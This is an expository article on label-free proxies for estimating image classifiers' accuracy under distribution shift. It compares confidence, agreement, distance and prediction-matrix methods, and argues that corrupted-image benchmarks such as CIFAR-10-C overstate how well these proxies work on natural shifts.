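# Corrupted-image benchmarks and natural shifts as tests of label-free accuracy proxies

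## Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, and its accuracy is the share it sorts correctly. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which give the correct class of each test picture. Suppose a hospital has twenty thousand unlabeled chest X-rays from its own machines and five pneumonia classifiers trained at other institutions. It wants to know which classifier to use and how often that one will be right. Its radiologists could label a few thousand X-rays to find out, but their time is expensive, and they would have to repeat the work when the machines or the patients change. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) starts from a similar case, in which an X-ray classifier is to be deployed at a new hospital.

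A label-free proxy is a cheaper substitute for those labels. It is a score computed from the unlabelled pictures and the classifier's outputs on them, and it should rise and fall with accuracy. The research goes by several names, including automatic model evaluation, unsupervised accuracy estimation and out-of-distribution performance prediction. *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments* (2021) uses "proxy" differently, to mean a labelled dataset that stands in for the unlabelled one when ranking classifiers.

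The source is the distribution used to train a classifier, and its developers normally still have some labelled validation examples from it. The target is the new distribution, where labels are missing. The two can differ because someone deliberately corrupted the images. A corruption is a programmed alteration, such as noise, blur or fog, that leaves the label unchanged. Its strength, called severity, usually runs from 1 to 5. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two collections of corrupted images, are among the most common benchmarks for proxies. A natural shift comes instead from how, where, when or from whom the data were collected, as with the hospital's X-rays.

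### What can change between source and target

A picture $x$ and its label $y$ occur together with probability $p(x,y)$. Under covariate shift, the distribution of pictures $p(x)$ changes, but the relation $p(y\mid x)$ between picture and label stays the same. For example, a new X-ray machine with higher contrast causes covariate shift, provided that a given picture still supports the same diagnosis. Under concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes. For example, the new hospital's radiologists might record a faint shadow as pneumonia where the old hospital's recorded it as healthy, so identical pictures would have different labels.

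*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines label shift in the usual way, as a change in how common each class is, $p(y)$, while the appearance of each class, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. For example, pneumonia might go from 5 to 30 per cent of X-rays in a bad winter, while the pneumonia cases look as they always did. The overall distribution of images also changes, because more of them show pneumonia.

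Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of subgroups. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for proxies, illustrates it with CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The training pictures show mostly blond women and dark-haired men, while the target pictures show mostly blond men. A hair-colour classifier that learned to use a person's sex as a clue will do badly on the target pictures, even though each picture is of a familiar kind.

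A move to another hospital can bring all four changes at once. A corruption comes closest to pure covariate shift, since the people in the pictures and the mix of classes stay the same. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. This is one reason every proxy depends on some assumption about the shift.

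### Proxies built on confidence

For each picture a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logits. A function called softmax turns these into $K$ probabilities that sum to one, $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$. The largest of them is the classifier's confidence in its answer. Average confidence (AC) over $n$ target pictures is

$$\mathrm{AC}_T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k f_k(x_i).$$

A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80 per cent of the pictures to which it gives confidence 0.8, and likewise at every other level. Mean confidence can then be read as an accuracy, because the two are equal when averaged over all levels. But the classifier must be calibrated on the target data, and modern networks are often overconfident even on source data. A common repair, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a single number chosen on the labelled source examples, and that number may not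 suit the target.

Difference of confidences (DoC) makes a weaker assumption. Guillory and colleagues define it as the drop in average confidence from source to target:

$$\mathrm{DoC}=\mathrm{AC}_S-\mathrm{AC}_T.$$

This is not yet an accuracy. To get one, assume that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does, and subtract the drop from the accuracy measured on labelled source examples:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T=\mathrm{Acc}_S-(\mathrm{AC}_S-\mathrm{AC}_T)=\mathrm{AC}_T-(\mathrm{AC}_S-\mathrm{Acc}_S).$$

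In the right-hand form, the bracket is the classifier's overconfidence on source data, so the estimate is average confidence on the target data minus this overconfidence. The estimate is exact if the classifier is equally overconfident on the target data, and too high if the shift increases its overconfidence.

Papers use the name DoC for different methods. Guillory and colleagues call the direct subtraction DoC-Feat and reserve "DoC" for a version that converts the drop in confidence into a drop in accuracy, using a linear regression fitted on labeled shifted datasets. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses "DOC" for the direct subtraction. Yu and colleagues describe DoC as the difference between the two averages, without source accuracy, and this omission matters a good deal when ranking classifiers.

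Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts confident answers instead of averaging confidences. Let $s(x)$ be a score of how sure the classifier is. It can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy $\sum_k f_k(x)\log f_k(x)$, which takes in all $K$ probabilities. First find the threshold $t$ at which the share of source examples scoring below $t$ equals the source error rate:

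$$\Pr_{x\sim S}\,[\,s(x)<t\,]=1-\mathrm{Acc}_S.$$

Then carry the same $t$ over to the target and take the share of pictures at or above it as the estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T=\Pr_{x\sim T}\,[\,s(x)\ge t\,].$$

ATC requires the number of examples above $t$ to match the number the classifier got right, both on the source and, with the same threshold, on the target. The examples themselves need not be the same.

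An invented example shows how far apart the three can land. The classifier below got eight of its ten source examples right.

| | Ten confidences, in descending order | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Target | 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.75 |

AC estimates accuracy as the average target confidence, which is 0.75. DoC subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target, 0.87 − 0.75 = 0.12, from the source accuracy of 0.80, which gives 0.68. For ATC, two of the ten source predictions are wrong, so the threshold must leave exactly two source confidences below it, and 0.75 does. Five of the ten target confidences are at least 0.75, so the ATC estimate is 0.50.

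The three methods therefore give estimates of 75, 68 and 50 per cent from the same ten numbers, and the hospital cannot tell from those numbers which estimate is right. ATC is also sensitive to the choice of threshold on so small a set. Thresholds of 0.71 and 0.79 fit the source data equally well, but would have given estimates of 60 and 40 per cent. With thousands of validation examples, neighbouring confidences are so close together that this ambiguity disappears, but the three methods may still disagree.

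### Agreement between classifiers

Two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ agree on a picture when they give it the same label, right or wrong. Their agreement on the target needs no labels at all:

$$\mathrm{Agr}_T(h,h')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{h(x_i)=h'(x_i)\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The simplest use of it reads agreement as accuracy, or disagreement as error. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) supplies a justification. Train the same network repeatedly with different random choices, and average the predictions of the copies. If that average is calibrated class by class, then the expected disagreement between two copies equals their expected error. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that checking this condition on new data takes labels, and that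 calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when one would want the estimate. It is easy to see how the reading could fail. If both copies take a hospital's printed marker for a sign of pneumonia, they will agree with each other and both be wrong.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement in a less direct way. On some shifts, the source and target accuracies of many classifiers fall on a straight line once one stretches both scales with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Baek and colleagues propose that the agreements of pairs of networks then fall on nearly the same line. Since agreements need no labels, one can fit the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ to them and use the result for accuracy:

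$$\Phi^{-1}(\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S)+b.$$

Say that the fit gives $a=0.8$ and $b=-0.3$, and that a classifier has source accuracy 0.90. The probit of 0.90 is 1.28, the line turns it into about 0.73, and the normal curve turns that back into an accuracy of about 0.77. A refined version, ALine-D, also brings in how often the classifier in question agrees with each of the others on the target. Every pair then gives one equation in two unknown accuracies,

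$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T(h))+\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T(h'))\big]=\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_T)+a\Big(\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(h))+\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S(h'))\big]-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_S)\Big),$$

and least squares solves them together, given at least three classifiers. The method has a built-in warning light that the confidence proxies lack: if the agreements do not lie on a line, there is little reason to trust the estimate. Here too the names overlap. "Agreement" is the raw rate in the comparisons of Baek and colleagues, and the line-based method in those of Yu and colleagues.

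### Distances and prediction matrices

The Fréchet distance compares the pictures as the network represents them. Each picture has a feature vector, usually the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. With $\mu$ for the mean of these vectors and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix, the distance is

$$\lVert\mu_S-\mu_T\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_T-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\big).$$

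(Guillory and colleagues print the first term without the square, but the usual form includes it.) For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. It measures how far the target has moved, but it is not on the scale of accuracy. Converting it requires a regression from distance to accuracy loss, fitted on shifted datasets with known labels, and the choice of those datasets becomes part of the proxy.

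Several other proxies are computed from the prediction matrix $P$, which has one row of $K$ class probabilities for each of the $n$ target images. *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking Across Diverse Test Conditions?* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out the weakness of confidence that motivates them: a classifier can be very confident while putting nearly every image in one class. The nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $P$, is larger when predictions are both confident and spread over the classes. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) divides it by its upper bound, $\sqrt{\min(n,K)\cdot n}$, so that test sets of different sizes can be compared.

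The nuclear norm is higher when predictions are spread evenly across classes, whether or not the true classes are evenly spread, so label shift can make it misleading. For example, a classifier that labels X-rays as healthy or diseased with full confidence scores 0.71 if it calls them all healthy and 1 if it calls half of them diseased. If only 5 per cent of the patients are ill, a perfect classifier with full confidence scores 0.85, less than the one that calls half the patients diseased. SoftmaxCorr, the proxy of Tu and colleagues, is meant to address this by comparing the classifier's predictions with class proportions that a separate vision-language model estimates.

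The remaining proxies need a sentence or so each.

- The matrix norm score (MaNo) of Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, is $\big(\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}^{\,p}\big)^{1/p}$ with $p=4$, where $Q$ is the prediction matrix after a normalisation that replaces softmax with a gentler function when the network looks badly calibrated.
- The dispersion score groups the target pictures by predicted class and measures how far the centre of each group lies from the centre of all the features.
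- Neighbourhood invariance is the rate at which the classifier gives lightly altered copies of a picture the same label.
- Meta-distribution energy averages, over the target pictures, an energy score that comes from a probability density called the Gibbs distribution.
- Confidence optimal transport (COT) takes as its estimate of the error the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of moving one distribution onto another, from the predicted probabilities on the target to the true labels on the source.
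- COTT sets a threshold on the individual transport costs, where COT takes their average.

*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023), which introduced COT and COTT, proves that COT never predicts a smaller error than AC does. This is a useful correction if classifiers are usually overconfident. But COT assumes that the target predictions should match the source's class proportions, so it will predict more error for a target where pneumonia really is more common.

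### Ranking targets and ranking classifiers

A researcher with labels can check a proxy in two ways. In an across-dataset test, the researcher runs one classifier on many target sets and checks whether the proxy tracks its accuracy. In an across-model test, the researcher runs many classifiers on one target set and checks whether the proxy ranks them correctly. Tu and colleagues note that accuracy estimation usually concerns a single classifier on various test sets, whereas they rank many classifiers on one. The hospital faces the across-model problem when it chooses among its five classifiers, and the across-dataset problem when it later wants to notice months when the chosen classifier's accuracy is low.

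Success at one does not imply success at the other. The following example lists accuracy, then average confidence, for two invented classifiers at three hospitals.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.92 | 0.70 / 0.86 |
| Classifier B | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.74 / 0.79 |

Along each row, AC falls whenever accuracy falls, so it passes the across-dataset test for both classifiers. Down each column, AC is higher for A, even though B is always more accurate, because A is more overconfident. This overconfidence causes no errors in the across-dataset test, which compares each classifier only with itself.

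DoC subtracts each classifier's source overconfidence. If that is 0.06 for A and 0.01 for B, the estimates at hospital 1 become 0.92 for A and 0.93 for B, which is the right order. At hospital 2 they tie at 0.86. At hospital 3 they are 0.80 for A and 0.78 for B, and the order is wrong again, because A's overconfidence grows faster than B's as conditions get worse.

Source accuracy can fail in the opposite way. It ranks classifiers well on any target where classifiers that do better on the source data also do better there. But each classifier's source accuracy is the same number for every target, so it cannot be used to tell whether the classifier does worse at one hospital than at another. The choice of classifiers in the across-model pool also affects how hard the test is. Yu and colleagues criticise earlier studies for comparing only classifiers of the same architecture (network design).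 They mix architectures in their own pools, as a hospital choosing among ready-made classifiers would probably have to.

### Rank correlation, R-squared and mean absolute error

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ looks only at order. Rank the $m$ classifiers (or target sets) by the proxy and again by true accuracy, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and compute, if there are no ties,

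$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. A proxy that ranks the hospital's five classifiers correctly except for swapping the best two scores 0.9, as does one that swaps only the worst two, but only the first mistake leads the hospital to buy the wrong classifier. Tu and colleagues therefore also report a weighted version of another rank measure, Kendall's, which is better suited to identifying the best item.

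R-squared asks how well a straight line through the proxy's scores reproduces the accuracies:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(\mathrm{Acc}_i-\text{fitted}_i)^2}{\sum_i(\mathrm{Acc}_i-\overline{\mathrm{Acc}})^2}.$$

$R^2$ is 1 when the points fit a line perfectly and 0 when the line predicts no better than the average accuracy $\overline{\mathrm{Acc}}$. Yu and colleagues prefer $\rho$, with some reason. A few very inaccurate classifiers at the edge of a plot can raise $R^2$ even when the proxy ranks the others badly, and a proxy that ranks every classifier correctly but along a curve scores below 1. Worse, $R^2$ ignores direction, so a proxy that falls linearly as accuracy rises scores 1.

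Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy,

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac1m\sum_i\big|\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_i-\mathrm{Acc}_i\big|,$$

in percentage points. It makes sense only for proxies that give an accuracy, such as AC, the DoC estimate, ATC and the agreement methods, or for scores that a regression has converted into one. It is the measure that answers the hospital's second question, how often the classifier will be right.

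Whether two proxies look different can depend on the measure. For one fixed classifier, on targets with the same classes, AC and the direct DoC estimate differ by a constant. Their $\rho$ and $R^2$ over any collection of target sets are therefore identical, and only their MAE can differ. If AC is 15 points too high on every set, it has $\rho=1$, $R^2=1$ and an MAE of 15 points. A low MAE can also mislead. If five classifiers have true accuracies of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84 per cent, and a proxy estimates 82 per cent for each, its MAE is 1.2 points, but it does not help the hospital choose between them.

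## How the corrupted-image benchmarks are built and why proxies score well on them

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C to compare how well different classifiers handle poor-quality images, not to test proxies. To make ImageNet-C, they wrote programs that damage a photograph in 15 ways and applied them to the validation set of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

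| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption programs runs at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. They wrote one spare corruption type per group for further experiments. Papers on proxies usually include the spare types, which brings the total to 19 types and 95 sets for CIFAR-10-C, and often for ImageNet-C.

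All 95 sets of CIFAR-10-C contain the same 10,000 test photographs, corrupted in different ways. The labels never change, so a photograph of a frog is labelled "frog" whether it has been made noisy or foggy, and each class makes up a tenth of every set. If a classifier gets 85 per cent right on one set and 60 per cent on another, only the corruptions can explain the difference. This is a sensible design for comparing classifiers, but a move to a new hospital can change the patients, the class proportions and the labelling all at once.

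Some proxies get help from the design that they would not get at the hospital. Confidence optimal transport and the nuclear norm can both go wrong when class proportions change, and in CIFAR-10-C they never change. Meta-distribution energy (MDE), the proxy of Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, benefits from the equal size of the sets. Their formula, rearranged for a set of $n$ pictures with energies $Z_i$, is

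$$\mathrm{MDE}=\log n+\Big(\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{Z_i}-\frac1n\sum_i Z_i\Big).$$

The bracketed term measures how unequal the energies are, while $\log n$ depends only on the size of the test set, not on the classifier. Every CIFAR-10-C set is the same size, so $\log n$ is constant and doesn't affect comparisons between sets. But if one hospital has 10,000 X-rays and another has 2,000, $\log n$ makes their scores differ by about 1.6 even when the energies have the same distribution, unless someone equalizes the set sizes first.

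Peng and colleagues tested the effect of changing the class proportions. They removed images from some classes of CIFAR-10-C at severity 2, so that the rarest class had a set fraction as many images as the most common one. MDE performed fairly well at fractions down to 0.4. At 0.2 and below, its error grew substantially, though it still did better than the nuclear norm.

### Results for MaNo, GdScore and MDE

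A stronger corruption removes more of the detail that a classifier relies on, so its confidence and accuracy fall together. Peng and colleagues show that as fog on CIFAR-10-C becomes more severe, accuracy falls and average energy, which is high when the logits are low, rises.

*MANO*, by Xie and colleagues, gives a geometric explanation of why logits can indicate accuracy. The size of a logit is proportional to the distance between the image's feature vector and the decision boundary for that class. If the boundaries run through regions that contain few images, the images near a boundary are the uncertain ones, and the average distance gives some information about accuracy. *MANO* notes that this assumption comes from work on data from a single distribution. A shift can bias the logits, and an image may then lie far from the boundary on the wrong side.

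They tested their matrix norm score (MaNo) and eleven other proxies on three networks: ResNet18, ResNet50 and a wide ResNet. The table gives the average $R^2$ for five of the proxies. Rotation prediction uses the network's accuracy at telling which way up a picture is.

| Proxy | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.899 | 0.977 |
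| Average confidence | 0.916 | 0.981 | 0.437 | 0.768 | 0.671 | 0.937 |
| MDE | 0.955 | 0.897 | 0.045 | 0.339 | 0.419 | 0.940 |
| Dispersion score | 0.972 | 0.939 | 0.338 | 0.431 | 0.069 | 0.801 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.840 | – | 0.849 | 0.832 | 0.588 | 0.530 |

Xie and colleagues describe the shifts in the last four columns as natural. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, so they don't closely resemble a change of hospital. RxRx1 resembles it more, because its microscope images of cells come from different experimental batches.

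Most proxies do much worse on the three style datasets than on corruptions, and their ranking changes. On CIFAR-10-C, the dispersion score gets 0.972 and rotation prediction 0.840, but on PACS they get 0.338 and 0.849, so choosing between them by their CIFAR-10-C results would give the worse proxy for PACS. Rotation prediction is an exception to the drop, since it does about as well on PACS and Office-Home as on CIFAR-10-C.

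MaNo falls least, but it owes part of this to its substitute for softmax, which it uses when a measure of the network's confidence over the whole target set is 5 or less. Xie and colleagues report that the measure was above 5 on the corruptions and at or below 5 on the natural shifts. So the formula that did so well on CIFAR-10-C is not the one behind the PACS result. With softmax throughout, ResNet18's $R^2$ on PACS is 0.541 instead of 0.827. (On Office-Home it makes almost no difference.)

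An overlapping team, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), proposed the gradient score (GdScore) in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*. GdScore gives each target picture a provisional label, which is the predicted class if the confidence is above 0.5 and a random class otherwise. It then computes the gradient for the network's last layer, which gives the direction and strength of the change that training on these labels would make to the layer's weights. The score is the size of this gradient. A network that does badly on the target should need a bigger change and so have a higher score.

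GdScore's average $R^2$ is 0.970 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.986 on ImageNet-C, but 0.837 on Office-Home and 0.608 on Office-31, which has pictures of office objects from a shopping site, a webcam and a better camera. On Camelyon17, which has tissue slides from several hospitals, it is 0.998, higher than on either corruption benchmark.

In a side experiment, the team varied the confidence threshold for provisional labels from 0 to 0.9. $R^2$ stayed between 0.959 and 0.972 on CIFAR-10-C but ranged from 0.114 to 0.685 on Office-31. A researcher using only CIFAR-10-C could therefore hardly have distinguished a good threshold from a very poor one.

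Peng and colleagues report average rank correlations between 0.985 and 0.994 for MDE on four corruption benchmarks. For natural image shifts, they report only the mean absolute error of the accuracies predicted from MDE, using a line fitted on corrupted sets. This error averages 1.8 points on four natural counterparts of CIFAR-10, 5.5 points on seven natural counterparts of ImageNet, and 2.9 points on Camelyon17. In all three cases, it is lower than for any other method they tested.

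These good results are hard to reconcile with MDE's $R^2$ of 0.045 on PACS. The shifts differ, since some of the CIFAR-10 counterparts are new images collected by nearly the same procedure, whereas a sketch of a dog looks very different from a photograph of one. The measure also matters, because MAE over a few targets can be low even when their predicted order is wrong. The unequal sizes of the PACS sets may also have hurt MDE through the $\log n$ term. Peng and colleagues themselves say that MDE sometimes does poorly on what they call "extreme" shifts.

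### How much evidence stands behind the correlations

The rank correlations of 1.000 on Camelyon17 and RxRx1 are weak evidence that proxies do as well on natural shifts as on corruptions. GdScore reaches 1.000 on Camelyon17 and MaNo reaches it on RxRx1, but plain average confidence does so on both. These correlations appear to be computed over only three target sets. Peng and colleagues list three sets for each dataset, one of them from the source distribution, and every rank correlation that the two papers print for a single network on these datasets is either 0.5 or 1, the only absolute values possible with three sets. Three sets have six possible orders, and two of those (the right one and its exact reverse) have an absolute rank correlation of 1, so a proxy with no information would score 1.000 one time in three.

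The GdScore paper and *MANO* both print absolute values, so a reversed ranking looks as good as a correct one. A few of the averages show that minus signs were dropped. On Office-31, the GdScore paper lists rank correlations of 0.714, 0.828 and 0.714 for the average entropy of the predictions, but gives their average as 0.276. That is correct only if one of the 0.714s is negative, so entropy apparently ranked the targets in opposite directions for different networks. Similarly, *MANO* lists 0.153, 0.104 and 0.244 for MDE on PACS, which average to the printed 0.065 only if the first is negative.

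There are also fewer separate tests than there appear to be. Both papers include four subpopulation-shift datasets from a collection called BREEDS, and both build them from ImageNet-C. As a result, eight of the twelve benchmarks in *MANO* and eight of the eleven in the GdScore paper consist of corrupted images.

On corruptions, all three papers compute a correlation for one trained network at a time and then average over two or more networks. These correlations are across datasets, so they don't show whether a proxy would pick the best of the hospital's five classifiers. *ODP-Bench* examines that question. Averaging can also hide large differences between networks. On PACS, average confidence has an $R^2$ of 0.594 with ResNet18 and 0.646 with the wide ResNet, but only 0.070 with ResNet50.

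The GdScore team trained a network on each domain of Office-31 and Office-Home and tested it on the others. Office-31 has three domains, which makes six pairs of source and target. The printed rank correlations are values that six points can produce, so the team may have pooled the pairs. If so, the correlation mixes three separately trained networks, each with its own level of overconfidence, while the CIFAR-10-C figure involves only one network. Some of the fall from 0.970 to 0.608 could then come from the pooling rather than from the natural shift.

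### Pooling over severities

A proxy can correlate well with accuracy over 95 corrupted sets just because the sets range from mild to severe corruption. In this invented example, mean accuracy at the five severities is 90, 80, 65, 50 and 35 per cent. Accuracy is 5 points above the mean on corruption type A and 5 points below it on type C, but the proxy reverses these differences. Each cell gives accuracy, then the proxy's value.

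| Severity | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 / 85 | 90 / 90 | 85 / 95 |
| 2 | 85 / 75 | 80 / 80 | 75 / 85 |
| 3 | 70 / 60 | 65 / 65 | 60 / 70 |
| 4 | 55 / 45 | 50 / 50 | 45 / 55 |
| 5 | 40 / 30 | 35 / 35 | 30 / 40 |

In every row the proxy ranks the three types exactly backwards, so its correlation with accuracy within a severity is −1. Over all 15 cells the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is about 0.92, and the rank correlation is 0.91. The reason is that the variance between severities is 394 and the variance between types is only 16.7. The first counts in the proxy's favour and the second against it:

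$$r=\frac{394-16.7}{394+16.7}\approx0.92.$$

None of the three papers' tables gives a correlation within a single severity level. Both papers by Xie and colleagues include scatter plots with darker points for higher severities, but only for ResNet18 on one of the BREEDS datasets. Peng and colleagues kept severity at 2 in their class-proportion test but reported the error, not a correlation.

MaNo and GdScore probably do not behave like the invented proxy. Their correlations are mostly above 0.99, and a backward ranking of the types could reach 0.99 in this example only if the type effects shrank from 5 points to about 1.7. Real corruption types differ by much more than that. Brightness at severity 5 is far gentler than Gaussian noise at severity 5, so a proxy that ignored the difference would not reach 0.99. The better proxies probably do put most types in the right order, but they are still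 ranking the amount of damage to the same photographs, which the severity number measures only roughly.

Some corruption types are harder to classify than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this. Before averaging a classifier's results over corruption types, they divide its errors on each type, summed over the five severities, by those of AlexNet, an older network. The proxy correlations have no such correction and depend heavily on these differences in difficulty.

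### Where source accuracy predicts target accuracy

Corruptions have mostly been the easy case so far, but there are exceptions, and the clearest involve source accuracy, the simplest across-model proxy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern networks. They plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy on probit scales and fitted a straight line. A good fit means that source accuracy ranks the models well on the target. The agreement method of Baek and colleagues also requires a good fit.

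| Target | What changes | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | a repeat of the CIFAR-10 collection | 0.997 |
| CINIC-10 | ImageNet pictures of CIFAR-10's classes | 0.991 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a repeat of the ImageNet collection | 0.996 |
| FMoW | satellite pictures from later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam | wildlife pictures from new camera traps | 0.881 pretrained, 0.536 from scratch |
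| CIFAR-10-C fog | corruption | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10-C brightness | corruption | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 with uncorrelated Gaussian noise | corruption | 0.44 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue slides from a new hospital | no precise trend |

The linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy stayed almost intact when satellite images from 2002–2013 were replaced with images from 2016–2018, but Gaussian noise, about the simplest corruption, ruined it. Miller and colleagues also found that every corruption gave a straighter line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and they leave the reason open.

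They do have an explanation for the noise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, whose pictures form Gaussian clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has source accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc}_S=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

If the shift multiplies $\Sigma$ by a constant $\gamma$, the probit of every classifier's accuracy shrinks by the same factor, $\sqrt\gamma$, and all the points lie on a line. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, with variance $s^2$, instead adds $s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ under the root. Among classifiers that are equally accurate on the source, those that rely on directions in which the source pictures vary little then lose more accuracy than those that rely on directions in which they vary a lot, so the points scatter.

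Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by generating Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. With the same collection of models, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This result supports the explanation, although the explanation is based on a linear classifier with two classes, a much simpler setting than a deep network classifying photographs. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not claim to know in general which shifts will preserve the linear trend.

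Among the natural shifts, the relation fails worst on Camelyon17, which is also the one most like the hospital's problem. Models that were right on 95 per cent of slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. GdScore's perfect rank correlation on the same dataset comes from ranking three sets for one network at a time, so it does not show whether GdScore could separate the networks that stay at 95 per cent from those that drop to chance.

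## Predictors fitted on corrupted images and tested on natural ones

The regression that predicts accuracy from Fréchet distance must be fitted on labelled shifted datasets, which are easy to make by corrupting labelled source images. A developer can measure how much each corruption lowers accuracy and fit a line that predicts the drop from the distance. The developer of a pneumonia classifier could do this before receiving any X-rays from the hospital. But the line will be accurate at the hospital only if a given distance goes with the same drop there as it did among the corruptions. Guillory and colleagues tested whether such a relationship carries over between shifts on ImageNet by fitting on one kind of shift and testing on another.

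### Two groups of corruptions and one of natural shifts

They used twelve ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-19, five ResNets, a ResNeXt, a wide ResNet, and three networks whose training included AugMix, DeepAugment or both. AugMix and DeepAugment distort the training pictures to make a network more robust. For each classifier and each shifted dataset $T$, the team computed a measure of difference from the source, $S_T$, and the accuracy gap $\Delta_T=\mathrm{Acc}_S-\mathrm{Acc}_T$. They then chose the line

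$$\widehat\Delta_T=w\,S_T+b$$

that gave the smallest squared error over a group of fitting datasets. To estimate accuracy on a new dataset, one puts its $S_T$ into the line and subtracts the predicted gap from the source accuracy. Some targets contain only a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so for those the team recomputed source accuracy on the same few classes.

Each classifier has its own line, so this is an across-dataset test, and the errors below are averages over the twelve classifiers.

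| Group | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Syn1 | 11 corruption types from ImageNet-C: noise, weather and digital |
| Syn2 | 8 corruption types: the four blurs, plus Gaussian blur, speckle noise, spatter and saturation |
| Natural | three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-Rendition (artworks and other depictions) |
| ImageNet-A | photographs selected to defeat an ImageNet classifier |

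The team put similar shifts in the same group so that the test shifts would be new to the regression. This worked less well for the corruptions than for the natural shifts. Speckle noise is in Syn2, although the three corruptions most similar to it are in Syn1, and spatter and saturation are the extra corruptions from the weather and digital categories. The test on held-out corruptions is therefore somewhat easier than it looks. The natural group is also smaller than it looks, because three of its six datasets are versions of ImageNet-V2.

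### Errors on held-out corruptions and on natural shifts

The comparison includes two more distances, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the discriminator A-proxy. The team used a simple form of MMD, the distance between the average feature vectors of source and target. The A-proxy is based on the error rate $e$ of a linear classifier trained to tell source images from target images by their features. The score is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier cannot tell the two apart and 2 when it makes no errors.

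The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. The first three rows involve no fitting, and the rest use lines fitted on Syn1.

| Estimate | Held-out corruptions (Syn2) | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy does not change | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| AC | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Direct DoC subtraction | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| DoC with regression | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 |
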